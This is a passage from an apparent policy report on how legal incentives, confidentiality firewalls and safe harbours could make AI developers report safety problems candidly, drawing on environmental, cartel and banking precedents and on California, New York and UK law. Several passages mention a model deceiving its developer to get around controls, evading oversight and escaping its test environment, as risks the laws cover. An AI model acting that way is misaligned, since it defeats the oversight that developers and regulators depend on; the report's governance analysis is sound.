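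The survey also combined privilege and immunity, which later research found have different effects. In Stafford's data, state immunity laws roughly doubled a typical facility's chance of disclosing, while privilege had no significant effect. Short and Toffel likewise found some evidence that immunity encouraged disclosure and none that privilege did. The effect of immunity was no longer significant when Stafford looked only at the largest waste producers, so it may be weaker for big companies, which are more like AI developers.

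Stafford's explanation is that privilege makes audits less risky for a company but gives it no direct reason to report the results. Encouraging testing and encouraging disclosure may therefore require different laws. Immunity can also be too broad. Guerrero and Innes linked sweeping immunity to more toxic pollution.

### What the regulator does next

A company that reports its own violations usually has to deal with the same regulator again. The EPA seems to inspect such companies less often afterwards, though it has never promised to. In Stafford's study, a disclosure in 2001 cut the chance of an inspection in 2002 by four-fifths on average. For a typical facility with past violations, the chance fell from 15.33% to 0.08%.

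This reward is large, and a company could abuse it by confessing to a missing form and then polluting during the following year, when inspectors are less likely to visit. Stafford thought the danger was real but small at the time, because few facilities disclosed anything and inspectors already ignored many facilities.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) tested whether facilities that reported their own violations deserved regulators' trust. They matched 688 of these facilities with others in the same industry that had the same recent record of inspections, violations and enforcement. Over the next five years, accidental and other one-off releases of toxic chemicals fell by 20% at the self-reporting facilities relative to the others, and air-pollution inspections fell by 17%.

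Both changes occurred mainly at facilities with clean records. At those with recent violations, releases fell by only 7%, which could easily have been chance, and inspectors visited as often as before. This conflicts with Stafford, who found that facilities with poor records were rewarded most. The two studies covered different environmental programmes and used different methods, so it is hard to say which describes the EPA better.

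Matching can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. A new manager who takes pollution seriously might both report past violations and repair valves. The facilities also report their own releases, although a facility that had become more candid should have reported more, not fewer. The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), concluded that self-reporting helps regulators identify companies that police themselves effectively. According to *Virtue or Else* in Stanford Social Innovation Review, later work by Toffel and Short suggested that being watched matters more than the size of the penalty.

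### The race to confess in a cartel

Competition authorities have had more success getting companies to admit serious offences. Members of a cartel secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers, and the evidence may consist of a few conversations in hotel rooms. Authorities therefore offer leniency, a reduced penalty for an offender that reports its own violation.

Until 1993 the US Justice Department decided case by case whether to prosecute a company that confessed to price-fixing, and it offered no leniency once an investigation had begun. Hardly anyone applied. In August 1993 it promised automatic immunity from prosecution to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation, provided the company stopped taking part and cooperated. The immunity also covered employees who cooperated, who could otherwise go to prison. A company could also qualify after an investigation had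 started if it was the first to confess and the department lacked the evidence to convict it. By 2001 applications had risen more than tenfold, according to Scott Hammond, then a senior official in the department.

The second company to confess can negotiate a lower fine but cannot get immunity. Suppose two companies run a cartel, the fine is 100 for each, and each expects to earn another 20 if the cartel continues. If the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering it unaided, silence costs each company 10 on average, less than the 20 it would give up by confessing. But if one company comes to believe there is a 20% chance that its partner will confess, its chance of being caught rises to 28%. Its expected fine is then 28, more than the 20 it would give up, so it should confess first. The partner can make the same calculation, which makes its own confession even more likely.

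Cartel members race to report only if they believe the authorities might discover the cartel. Otherwise, each company would keep its profits by staying silent and would expect its partner to do the same. Often something has to weaken this trust, such as a raid on another cartel or a complaint from a suspicious customer. The race also depends on the companies sharing a secret, because each fears what the other can prove.

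Nobody can count undetected cartels, so researchers infer the effect of leniency from those that are discovered. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) uses every American criminal cartel case over a 20-year period spanning the 1993 reform. Miller reasoned that better detection should cause an initial rise in discoveries as the authorities uncover existing cartels. If companies also become less willing to form new ones, discoveries should later fall below their original level because fewer cartels will exist.

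Miller found this pattern. His estimates imply that the reform raised the rate at which the authorities detected cartels by about 60% and cut the rate at which companies formed them by a similar proportion. These effects are large, but they come from one reform in one country. The Justice Department was also pursuing international cartels more aggressively in the 1990s, which could have produced part of the pattern.

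Steffen Brenner found no clear evidence that the European Commission's first leniency programme, introduced in 1996, made collusion harder. It offered the first company to confess at least 75% off its fine, but the Commission did not guarantee full immunity until 2002. A more certain discount may work better, but Brenner's data ended in 2003, too early to judge the revised programme.

Customers can still sue a company that receives leniency for confessing, and American law normally entitles them to three times their losses. In 2004 Congress limited this to their actual losses if the company also helps them with their case. Legislators had evidently concluded that the threat of private claims was discouraging confessions.

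### Do AI companies share their secrets?

An AI company that hides a bad test result usually acts alone. Its rivals don't know about the result and can't report it, so the company has no reason to hurry to report it first. A race to report could start only if several developers had agreed to conceal something, such as a weakness in all their models. There is no public evidence of such an agreement.

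People outside an AI company know some of its secrets. Evaluators see its tests, cloud providers run its computers, and the victims of an escaped model may trace the attack. These people may alert the authorities, but most would gain no immunity by reporting first because they have done nothing wrong.

A company's employees are the closest equivalent to a cartel's other members, because they can report what the company hides. Suppose that each employee who knows of a hidden result has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 63% if 100 people know and 3% if three do. A company should therefore expect a widely circulated risk assessment to come out, and may decide to disclose it first. An early worry that two engineers mentioned to their manager is much safer to hide.

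### Examiners inside the bank

Bank regulators inspect banks themselves rather than relying only on what banks report. In the United States they must examine most insured banks on site at least once every 12 to 18 months, and at the largest banks teams of examiners work all year round. They read internal reports, attend meetings and question staff. Their agencies can also order a bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. These examiners plainly know far more about banks than AI institutes know about models, which suggests that strong powers don't prevent access.

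Confidentiality is part of the arrangement between banks and their regulators. Examination reports and ratings belong to the regulator, and the bank may not publish them. Courts also recognise a bank examination privilege, which lets regulators withhold their opinions and recommendations from private litigants. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington explained that good supervision depends on the quality of communication between banks and their regulators. The privilege doesn't protect purely factual information, and a judge can override it for good cause. But together with the rule that lets banks show regulators their lawyers' advice without waiving privilege, it lets a bank argue frankly with its examiner without automatically exposing the discussion to plaintiffs.

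An AI company that writes to Britain's institute is in nearly the opposite position, since the institute cannot punish it but offers no special privilege against lawsuits. It is hard to say whether this difference makes bankers more candid than AI developers. Examiners learn much of what they know through their right to inspect banks, and nobody has measured how much bankers would volunteer to a body with no powers.

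Regulators with access to a company's information may still not act on it, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and the bank failed.

The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses. In late 2021 they issued six findings about the bank's ability to cope with withdrawals. The following May they criticised its board, risk management and internal audit, and that summer they lowered its rating and began preparing an enforcement agreement. The agreement was unfinished when the bank collapsed. At that point the bank had 31 outstanding supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In successive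 examinations, supervisors had also noted problems with how the bank handled interest-rate risk, but they had not issued a formal finding about them.

The review blamed the bank's managers first. It also described supervisors who felt they had to keep gathering evidence before acting. It attributed this partly to a policy of lighter supervision under the Federal Reserve's previous vice chair, who disputed it. The supervisors knew enough to be worried but did not use their powers in time, so a lack of candour was hardly the main problem.

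Confidentiality may have made this worse, because depositors and investors could not see the 31 findings and so could not press the bank to act on them. Close relations with a company can also make an examiner less strict. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York led by the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. An AI regulator that depended on developers' goodwill for access would be similarly tempted to go easy on them.

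### When confession pays

Four conditions recur in these industries: a good chance of detection, a clear reduction in the penalty for self-reporting, confidentiality, and repeated dealings with the regulator. The table shows how far each arrangement meets them, with the EU AI Office for comparison.

| Arrangement | Detection without a confession | Discount for confessing | Confidentiality | Repeated dealings |
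|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | Low for most facilities, high in targeted industries | Up to all of the gravity part | Limited | Yes, often with fewer inspections afterwards |
| Cartel leniency | Low, until a partner may confess | Full immunity for the first | Fairly strong before charges | Few |
| Bank examination | High | None fixed, but quiet correction instead of a public order | Strong | Continuous |
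| EU AI Office | High for access to models, very low for early worries | None fixed | Protects trade secrets, but has no firewall | Frequent, with few companies |

No arrangement needs all four conditions. Cartel members confess without much of a continuing relationship with the regulator, and polluters without much confidentiality. Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another, but only up to a point. Forgiving the whole part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation achieved little where inspectors rarely came, and the certainty of detection inside a bank was of limited use when supervisors hesitated to act.

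The AI Office's biggest advantage is probably that it will deal with the same few companies repeatedly. A developer that releases several models a year has a reason to want the regulator's trust, and can earn it by reporting problems the Office would never have found. But the EPA's experience suggests that such a developer would first be tempted to report problems that would do it little harm to admit, such as a late document or a minor incident.

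## Can legal protections let a regulator receive candid information?

The EPA encourages violators to confess by reducing their penalties. A legislature can also keep penalties the same but restrict who may see a disclosure or how they may use it. The FAA did this for its own enforcement when it gave up using pilots' reports to NASA. Researchers have proposed similar protections for AI companies, and California and New York have passed laws that keep some AI safety reports confidential.

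### A firewall inside the AI Office

Pistillo and Stix suggested a firewall for the EU AI Office that would let a company confide in the AI safety unit without telling the officials who enforce the AI Act.

They offered two examples from EU financial law: Article 70 of Regulation (EU) No 1095/2010, which created the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), and Article 76 of Directive 2014/65/EU, which covers investment firms and markets. They describe both articles as letting officials disclose what they learn only in a form that doesn't identify individual firms. This limits disclosure to outsiders, but a firewall has to limit what happens to the information inside the authority.

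The wording of Article 76, in *Title VI Competent Authorities*, supports this reading. It forbids officials, auditors and experts to "divulge" confidential information, and a supervisor who gives a broker's file to a colleague in enforcement has probably not divulged it. ESMA's *Article 18 Professional secrecy*, a similar rule from elsewhere in EU financial law, expressly lets authorities use confidential information in their own work and in related administrative or court proceedings. ESMA also treats its own secrecy rule as a rule about leaks. Its *Record Professional Secrecy* (2025) describes investigations under Article 70 into "unauthorised disclosure" by people who work for the authority but are not on its staff.

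These rules therefore protect a broker from its rivals and the press, but not from its regulator. Even the protection against outsiders has exceptions. Article 76 is subject to national criminal and tax law, and ESMA's *Article 102*, which covers investment funds, allows some confidential information to be disclosed in civil proceedings after a bankruptcy. The AI Act already has a similar confidentiality rule, so copying the financial ones would add little.

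A firewall may still be a sound idea, but the EU would have to write the rule from scratch. The rule would need to ban the safety unit from passing information to enforcers, keep the unit's files and managers separate from theirs, and cover staff who move between the two. It would also need a penalty for officials who broke it.

The firewall would be difficult to staff. The Office has few AI safety specialists, and the enforcers need them to tell whether a company's answers make sense. If the firewall kept those specialists out of enforcement, the Office would have to hire a second team or enforce the Act without enough experts.

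### Tips and emergencies

A firewall that stops a safety unit from sharing documents with enforcers may not stop its staff from giving them hints. Suppose a company tells the unit that its new model did alarmingly well on a test of virology knowledge, and someone from the unit informally suggests that the enforcers ask about virology. The enforcers then formally request the test results, and the company has to hand them over. The enforcers never used the original disclosure as evidence, but it led them to the problem.

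EU law has allowed something close to this. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national competition authorities could not use as evidence what the banks had told the European Commission in a separate procedure. But the authorities could take the information into account when deciding whether to open their own case, because they did not have to suffer "acute amnesia".

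American criminal law is stricter. When prosecutors compel a witness to testify under immunity, they cannot use the testimony or anything derived from it against the witness. If they later prosecute that witness, *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) requires them to prove that their evidence came from an independent source, which can be very hard. In 1990 an appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair because the trial court had not made sure that witnesses were unaffected by what he had told Congress under immunity. An AI regulator bound by the same rule might lose a strong case because one of its enforcers had read a memo containing protected information.

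The safety unit would also need an exception for imminent danger. If a company reported that a thief had just copied the weights of a dangerous model, no government would expect the unit to keep the report confidential. NASA also forwards reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. The AI Office would probably need its exception more often, because the staff behind the firewall could not order anyone to restrict or withdraw a model and would have to tell the people who could.

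One compromise would let the Commission use such a warning to stop the danger but not to impose a fine. This might not reassure companies much. In the earlier decision model, a sanction had a one-in-ten chance and would cost the company 50, so the expected cost was 5. If 40 of that 50 came from losing the product and 10 from the fine, ruling out the fine would reduce the expected cost only to 4.

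A company with the most urgent news would therefore benefit least from the firewall. That may be acceptable, because officials can define an emergency well enough to make reporting it compulsory. The firewall would be more useful for results that are worrying but not urgent, such as the precursory capabilities that Pistillo and Stix wanted companies to report. For that to work, the exception for "imminent danger" has to be defined narrowly, or a cautious official would pass along almost everything.

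### What a safe harbour might cover

Another way to protect companies is a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed one as part of a system in which developers report safety information to governments, each other and independent experts. Two of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the lead author did the work there, so the proposal comes partly from the industry whose liability it would limit.

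Kolt and colleagues worried that disclosure could expose developers to lawsuits, and that a duty to disclose test results could discourage rigorous testing. They proposed protecting companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", modeled on existing environmental and financial rules. The proposal is two sentences long and could mean several things. The table shows how three readings would apply to the earlier example, in which a developer sends a memo about biological weapons and victims' families later sue.

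| Protection | What the developer gains | What it still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for the act of reporting | Nobody can sue or punish it for sending the memo | The memo is still evidence of what it knew |
| Ban on using the report as evidence | Regulators and families cannot rely on the memo | They can prove the same facts from its test results and emails |
| Immunity for the underlying conduct | It escapes some or all liability for releasing the model | Whatever claims the immunity leaves out |

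Pistillo and Stix point to Article 37 of the EU's anti-money-laundering directive, Directive (EU) 2015/849, which protects businesses and their staff from liability when they disclose information in good faith. It mainly protects the act of reporting. A bank that suspects a customer of laundering money must tell the authorities, and without protection the customer might sue it for breach of confidence.

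An AI developer that reports a customer for trying to build a weapon is in much the same position as the bank, and a similar rule would suit it. But a developer that reports the failure of its own safeguards fears what the report reveals about itself. The money-laundering rule is a poor precedent for that case. Leniency for cartels and the EPA's Audit Policy are closer, since they reduce the penalty for the reported conduct.

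The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 combines the first two protections. It shields companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of a hacking attack, and bars federal, state and local authorities from using that information to regulate a company's lawful activities. Because the bar covers only lawful activities, a company is still exposed if its report reveals a violation. The information is also much less embarrassing to the company than an AI risk assessment, because details such as the address of a hostile server are mostly evidence of the hacker's wrongdoing.

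Kolt and colleagues would combine the safe harbour with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and with independent auditors to help detect it. They also suggest incentives that require no immunity. Only developers that contributed safety information would receive it from others. Developers could also pay a bond on joining and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. Even an institute with no enforcement powers could then withhold money, but someone would have to judge each company's good faith, which starts to look like enforcement.

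The other protections Kolt and colleagues propose would do little to help a regulator receive candid information. They would let developers report anonymously to rivals and outside experts, but they think governments with good security should know which company a report came from. They would also let developers disclose some dangerous capabilities to only some government bodies, so a company could keep this information from its regulator unless the chosen body passed it on.

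### How much protection is enough?

The earlier model, still with invented numbers, gives a rough idea of how these protections combine. As before, the company gains 2 by sharing and expects to lose 1 from leaks and 5 from a regulator's sanction. Suppose the disclosure also adds 1 to its expected losses from private lawsuits.

| Protection | Expected cost of telling the regulator |
|---|---|
| None | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
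| Immunity for the act of reporting | About 7 |
| Ban on using the report in private lawsuits | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Firewall that stops nine disclosures in ten from reaching enforcers | 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 |
| Both the firewall and the ban | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |

The company loses less than the 2 it gains only in the last row. Even then, it has to believe that the firewall will stop more than four in five disclosures.

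A legislature could also combine the firewall with a penalty for concealment. Without any protection, a regulator that detects one concealment in five needs a penalty above 25 to deter it. With the firewall alone, a penalty just above 2.5 is enough. If the regulator detects only one in fifty, the firewall lowers the necessary penalty from 250 to 25. A firewall may be most useful to a body that can also demand information, since moderate penalties would then deter much more concealment.

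### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She signed a second bill on 27 March 2026 that replaced the Act's text with one much closer to California's, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

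The table is based on the text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the replacement bill published by the New York State Senate, and a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
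| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Risks from the developer's own use of its models | Large developers send a summary of any assessment, normally every three months | The same |
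| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways. Three involve actual harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

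The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the fourth resembles an early warning. A break-in during testing, like those of summer 2026, would apparently not count as a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer.

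Earlier versions of both laws had broader reporting rules and higher penalties. An analysis for the California Legislature lists late changes that limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In New York, the 2025 text published by the New York State Senate covered specified incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no critical harm had occurred. The original maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

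Officials may learn more from the summaries of internal risks than from the incident reports. The summaries cover risks from models that the public may never see, including the risk that a model will evade its developer's oversight. In California, the developer writes the summary, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the full assessment behind it.

### Confidential from whom?

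California and New York both exempt incident reports and internal-risk assessments from their public-records laws, so a journalist, rival or plaintiff's lawyer cannot get them simply by filing a request. But New York's exemption for internal-risk assessments cites section 1421 of the state's business law, while the duty to send summaries of those assessments is in section 1422. A court would probably overlook the mistake, but a cautious company lawyer might still doubt that the summaries are protected.

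Both laws let the reports reach enforcers. In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the state's attorney general may send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets and security. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the law. New York's office must consider sending incident reports and internal-risk summaries to the attorney general, where appropriate.

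California is more careful with the internal-risk summaries. SB 53 does not list them among the documents that officials may pass on, and it limits access to staff with "a specific need to know". This is the closest either state comes to a firewall, though the law does not exclude enforcers from having such a need.

Both laws also preserve existing legal rights and remedies, so the victims' families in the earlier example could still demand the company's copy of a report through discovery. Private individuals cannot sue over violations of New York's RAISE Act, but they could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

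California gives stronger protection to employees. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Immunity for the act of reporting is useful because an engineer mostly fears retaliation by the employer. But an engineer with only a vague worry could not be sure of qualifying, and late changes to the bill removed the protection for contractors.

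New York slightly encourages developers to report before they have all the facts. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when an unrelated party has modified its model.

California has not yet published figures on how many reports it has received. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the first anonymised report on incidents by 1 January 2027. New York's is due a year later. A low number could mean few incidents, a narrow definition of an incident, or companies not reporting them. The reporting rules Counsel Stack published in 2026 were the same as those California passed in 2025.

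Federal law could still override both. In late 2025 the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override state laws, and a court could find that a state law conflicts with federal law. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a federal testing agreement with strict secrecy terms could conceivably limit what California learns.

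California and New York can both accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule instead of reports under their own rules. New York would still require a copy, but California would not, so a developer could satisfy California's rule without reporting anything to the state.

### Evidence for injured people

Stronger protections would have drawbacks, and some might fall on people harmed by an AI model. If the law barred the weapons memo from court, the families would lose some of their clearest evidence of what the company knew. That evidence could matter most for punitive damages.

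Supporters of a shield can reply that it needs to cover only the report, so the families could still obtain the underlying test results and emails. A shield this narrow would remove only the legal risk that disclosure adds. But a developer could then put its frankest analysis in the protected report and keep very little in its ordinary files.

A legislature could respond by requiring developers to keep normal risk assessments that remain open to discovery. SB 53 already has a modest rule of this sort for published documents, which requires a developer that removes sensitive passages to keep the full version for five years. The more such records the law requires, the less a company gains from having its report shielded, so legislators would have to decide how much of the families' access to evidence to give up for more candid reports.

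### Reporting to gain protection

Companies might also report strategically. If a regulator could not use a disclosure or anything derived from it, a developer might report every problem it could think of and later argue that the regulator's whole case came from those reports. A similar argument succeeded in North's appeal.

Legislators could limit protection to information that the regulator did not already have and that the company reported before an investigation began. They could also exclude reports made in bad faith and documents that existed before the report. These conditions are sensible, but each gives a company's lawyer another reason to doubt that the protection will apply. Pilots face the same problem with the FAA's condition that a violation be "inadvertent". A company may disclose more under a limited rule it can rely on than under a generous one that might not apply.

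### Hiding the regulator's own mistakes

Secrecy can protect officials as well as companies. If a regulator received a clear warning and did nothing, outsiders might never find out, just as Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could not see its supervisors' findings.

*Towards a Single Standard of Professional Secrecy* (Badenhoop, 2019) discusses this conflict between secrecy and the accountability of financial supervisors. In *Baumeister* (2018), one of the cases it covers, a defrauded investor asked the German financial supervisor for its files on the company responsible. The EU's Court of Justice held that not everything in a supervisor's files is confidential, and that business secrets normally lose their protection after five years.

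An AI law could set a similar time limit. Test scores for a five-year-old model would hardly help a rival, though instructions for making a weapon would still be dangerous. Until the limit expired, an auditor or a parliamentary committee could read the reports in private and check how officials had responded. The anonymised annual reports planned in California and New York are a weaker check, since they could state how many incidents the office reviewed without showing whether it did anything useful about them.

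However, every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies may withhold information if an institute shares their secrets too widely, especially if the institute cannot compel disclosure or does not know what to ask for. Thurnherr was writing about sharing between institutes, but companies might have the same concern about sharing with a committee of politicians.

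### Will the promise last?

A company that discloses a danger today has to rely on officials it has never met to keep the disclosure confidential. If the biological attack in the earlier example killed thousands of people, and the safety unit turned out to have a memo describing the danger, prosecutors, ministers and a public inquiry would all want the memo. A government that refused to release it would appear to be protecting the company.

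Governments have broken such promises in emergencies. In 1940 the United States promised to keep census answers confidential. Congress suspended that protection in 1942, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

Legal protection can also expire if legislators don't renew it in time, as happened when Congress let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. A clause in the Act preserved the protection for information companies had already shared, and an AI law should probably include one too. But a legislature could still repeal that clause along with the rest of the protection.

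A statute is still harder to reverse than a policy an agency can withdraw by itself. NASA has a stronger safeguard because it discards the names of pilots who file reports, so no later government can obtain them. An AI safety unit could likewise discard the name of an engineer who reported a concern, but it would usually have to keep a record of which company's model was dangerous.

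## Should the institute become the regulator, or should the two be separate?

Officials can keep a promise of confidentiality more easily if punishing companies is somebody else's job. A government that wants both candid disclosure and enforcement therefore has to decide how many bodies to create and which powers to give each. Britain is the most useful example, because it has a well-regarded institute, no law governing the most capable AI models and several rival proposals for one. There are four main designs:

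- An advisory institute tests models by agreement and has no powers. Britain has this now.
- A merged body tests models and can also restrict them or punish the companies that make them.
- A separate regulator holds the enforcement powers and takes advice from an institute that has none.
- An inspecting institute can compel companies to give it access, but cannot order changes or punish them for what it finds. The US National Transportation Safety Board works in roughly this way.

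### Who wants what

In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, proposes turning the AI Security Institute into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 calculations, the threshold at which the EU originally presumed systemic risk. A data centre would need another if it could perform more than 10^17 calculations a second. A company building on a licensed model would need the third, but approval would be automatic unless its product made the model significantly more capable.

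The data-centre threshold is low. A centre that just reached it would need to run at full speed for more than three years to perform 10^25 calculations, so the regulator would license many operators with no prospect of training a leading model.

ControlAI's proposed AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model. ControlAI would also ban systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and systems that improve other AI systems. The second ban would outlaw a practice already in use at the leading companies. At the end of November the institute's directors told the prime minister that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models", in a letter he read out to MPs. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

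Ritchie would create a new regulator and leave the institute as it is. The regulator would enforce much of what companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including testing before release. He takes the candour argument seriously and responds by proposing "strict information-sharing limits" between the two bodies. He argues that companies already trust the institute not to pass their secrets to the competition authority or to Ofcom, the communications regulator, so they could trust it not to pass them to the new regulator either.

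That trust hasn't been seriously tested, because neither of those regulators can withdraw a model for being dangerous. Ritchie also says that Britain solved the same problem in financial services decades ago. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the Financial Conduct Authority both supervises firms and fines them.

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, which Ritchie co-wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2025, proposes a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development. Such a regulator sets outcomes and lets companies work out how to achieve them. This suits a fast-moving technology better than ControlAI's fixed bans do. But a company may find it harder to tell whether what it is about to disclose is a breach, which gives it a reason to disclose less.

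According to MLex, the Ada Lovelace Institute's July 2026 report calls for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identifies harm. Either a new body or an enlarged institute could hold both these information and enforcement powers.

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no legal power to obtain models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release. The committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, with research institutions informing the decision. This is closest to the separate design, since the institute would supply evidence and somebody else would act on it.

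The committee also credits voluntary cooperation with making the institute's "invaluable work" possible, and says it "must be protected and strengthened". That may be difficult if the state also gains the power to demand models. If companies start to treat each request as a legal demand, their lawyers may provide only what is asked for.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, covers a broader set of problems, from sexualised deepfakes to the profiling of prisoners. The committee of MPs and peers found that many regulators deal with AI but no single body co-ordinates them. It wants an oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). A body with such a wide remit would deal with thousands of companies, and might give less attention to the handful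 that build the most capable models.

### From a manifesto promise to a cyber bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. According to ControlAI, the government also promised to make the institute a statutory body rather than an advisory one. Statutory status would not necessarily have made it a regulator, and no such law followed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* noted in 2025 that the government had yet to keep its promise, and in November 2026 the business committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

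In autumn 2026 ministers had not committed to a particular form of AI regulation. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, said the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

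Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. He promised stronger cyber defences and a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. He also said he would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services, but he did not announce a regulator.

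That bill updates rules covering energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as a minister explained in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. The government tabled an amendment on AI on 19 October, and published accounts of it differ a good deal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and sanction those that refuse.

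Both descriptions could be accurate, because ministers may want a broad power but plan to use it narrowly. Smith says the clause could reach an AI developer if an energy company or data centre used its model, because the developer might then count as a critical supplier. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and an industry consultation will follow, so companies may not know for some time what they would have to disclose.

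In Smith's account, the government would hold the powers, not the institute, and politicians would apply the sanctions. But sector regulators enforce the existing cyber rules, so ministers could leave much of the work to them. Either way, Britain would keep enforcement separate from the institute, but only for AI that essential services depend on.

The bill was not yet law on 30 November 2026, when the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* stated that the government "will pass" it and would table another amendment, on whether the rules should cover government services. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would give ministers much stronger "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, during an emergency.

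### Two weeks before release

Suppose that two weeks before a planned release, an American developer finds that its new model can break into water companies' control systems, and that the model's safeguards don't reliably prevent this. The engineers think they need a month to fix the problem. The table shows what would happen under each design.

| Design | Who learns of it? | Who can stop a British release? | What does the company risk by telling? |
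|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory institute | The institute, if the company tells it or lets it test the model | Only the company | Leaks, lawsuits and pressure from ministers |
| Merged body | The regulator, through licence conditions or its own tests | The regulator | Its launch date and perhaps its licence |
| Separate regulator | The regulator gets whatever the law requires, and the institute whatever else the company volunteers | The regulator, once it knows | Its launch date, if the news reaches the regulator |
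| Inspecting institute | The institute, if it asks for the right test or the company volunteers the result | Only the company | Leaks, lawsuits and pressure from ministers |

An advisory institute could be quite useful here. Judging by its quick work on Mythos, two weeks might be enough to confirm the danger and suggest better safeguards. If the company decided to release the model anyway, the institute could warn ministers and water companies but could not delay the launch.

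The merged body could act fastest, because the people who understood the result would work alongside those who could issue an order. To get its licence under ControlAI's plan, the developer would already have filed its procedures for shutting down a dangerous model. But the plan also bans models from accessing external systems in ways the regulator considers unsafe. If the engineers had discovered the problem because the model got out of its test environment, reporting it could mean admitting that the company had broken the rules.

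The earlier decision model roughly shows the company's incentives. It assumed a 10% chance of a sanction, which suits an ambiguous finding. This danger is plain, so suppose the chance is 60%. A sanction still costs the company 50 and leaks cost 1, but expert help is now worth more, say 5. These figures are again invented.

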